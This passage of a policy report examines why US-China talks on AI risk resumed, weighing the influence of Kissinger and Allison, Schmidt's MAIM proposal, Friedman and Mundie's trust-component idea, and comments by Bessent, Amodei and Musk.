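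### Where the advocates were

The officials' explanations of why the talks resumed do not mention Kissinger's surviving colleagues. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times pointed to Mythos, and so did Bessent when he described how quickly American models were becoming more powerful. Guo and Wang Yi, in their reported remarks, credited the two presidents. Bessent's phrase about two AI superpowers matches the language of Kissinger and Allison's essay, but it was common well before 2023. The investor Kai-Fu Lee published a book called *AI Superpowers* in 2018.

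The order of events also makes direct influence less likely. Kissinger and Allison's essay and Schmidt's MAIM proposal had both been public for a year or more, but the Trump administration showed little interest in official talks on AI risk until Mythos appeared, then changed course within a few weeks. The advocates may have helped less directly, by making an agreement with China respectable before one was needed. But an emergency line between rivals is an old idea, and at Woodside Xi and Wang had reportedly wanted one for AI.

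Bessent's plan to keep powerful models from non-state actors resembles the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, and it would begin to fill the gap in export rules that Schmidt pointed out in November 2025. MAIM was meant to lead to an agreement through mutual threats, but neither Bessent nor his Chinese counterparts described the talks as a result of such threats. The administration's public position is closer to Schmidt's testimony that America must win. Bessent told CNBC that the technological lead of American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

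In 2024 Allison predicted that Washington would do little to limit AI without a catastrophe, and so far he has been largely right. Fear of Mythos led the administration to talk to Beijing, but Bessent stressed in May that all of American companies' safety work with the government had been voluntary.

In September 2025 Thomas Friedman, who had questioned Kissinger at MIT in 2019, published a New York Times column, "The One Danger That Should Unite the U.S. and China", presenting ideas he had developed with Mundie. The two men wanted Washington and Beijing to agree on a common system of trust for AI, with a component inside each machine that would check the machine's actions against the law and widely shared moral norms. This was more ambitious than anything on Bessent's list for Shenzhen. It is a more concrete form of the "baseline constraints" in *Genesis* and has the same weakness, because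 each government would want to inspect the component before relying on the other's machines.

Musk had more to say about the pace of AI than about China. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, with outside evaluators inside the companies and cooperation between countries. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Musk answered, "Dario is right." This was consistent with what he had said in 2023 about a pause, but it did not commit his own company to anything. Two weeks later, as Xi ended his visit to Washington, China Radio International's Korean-language site ran a headline on remarks by Musk, who called Xi a great leader and credited the Chinese team for the success of Tesla's Shanghai factory.
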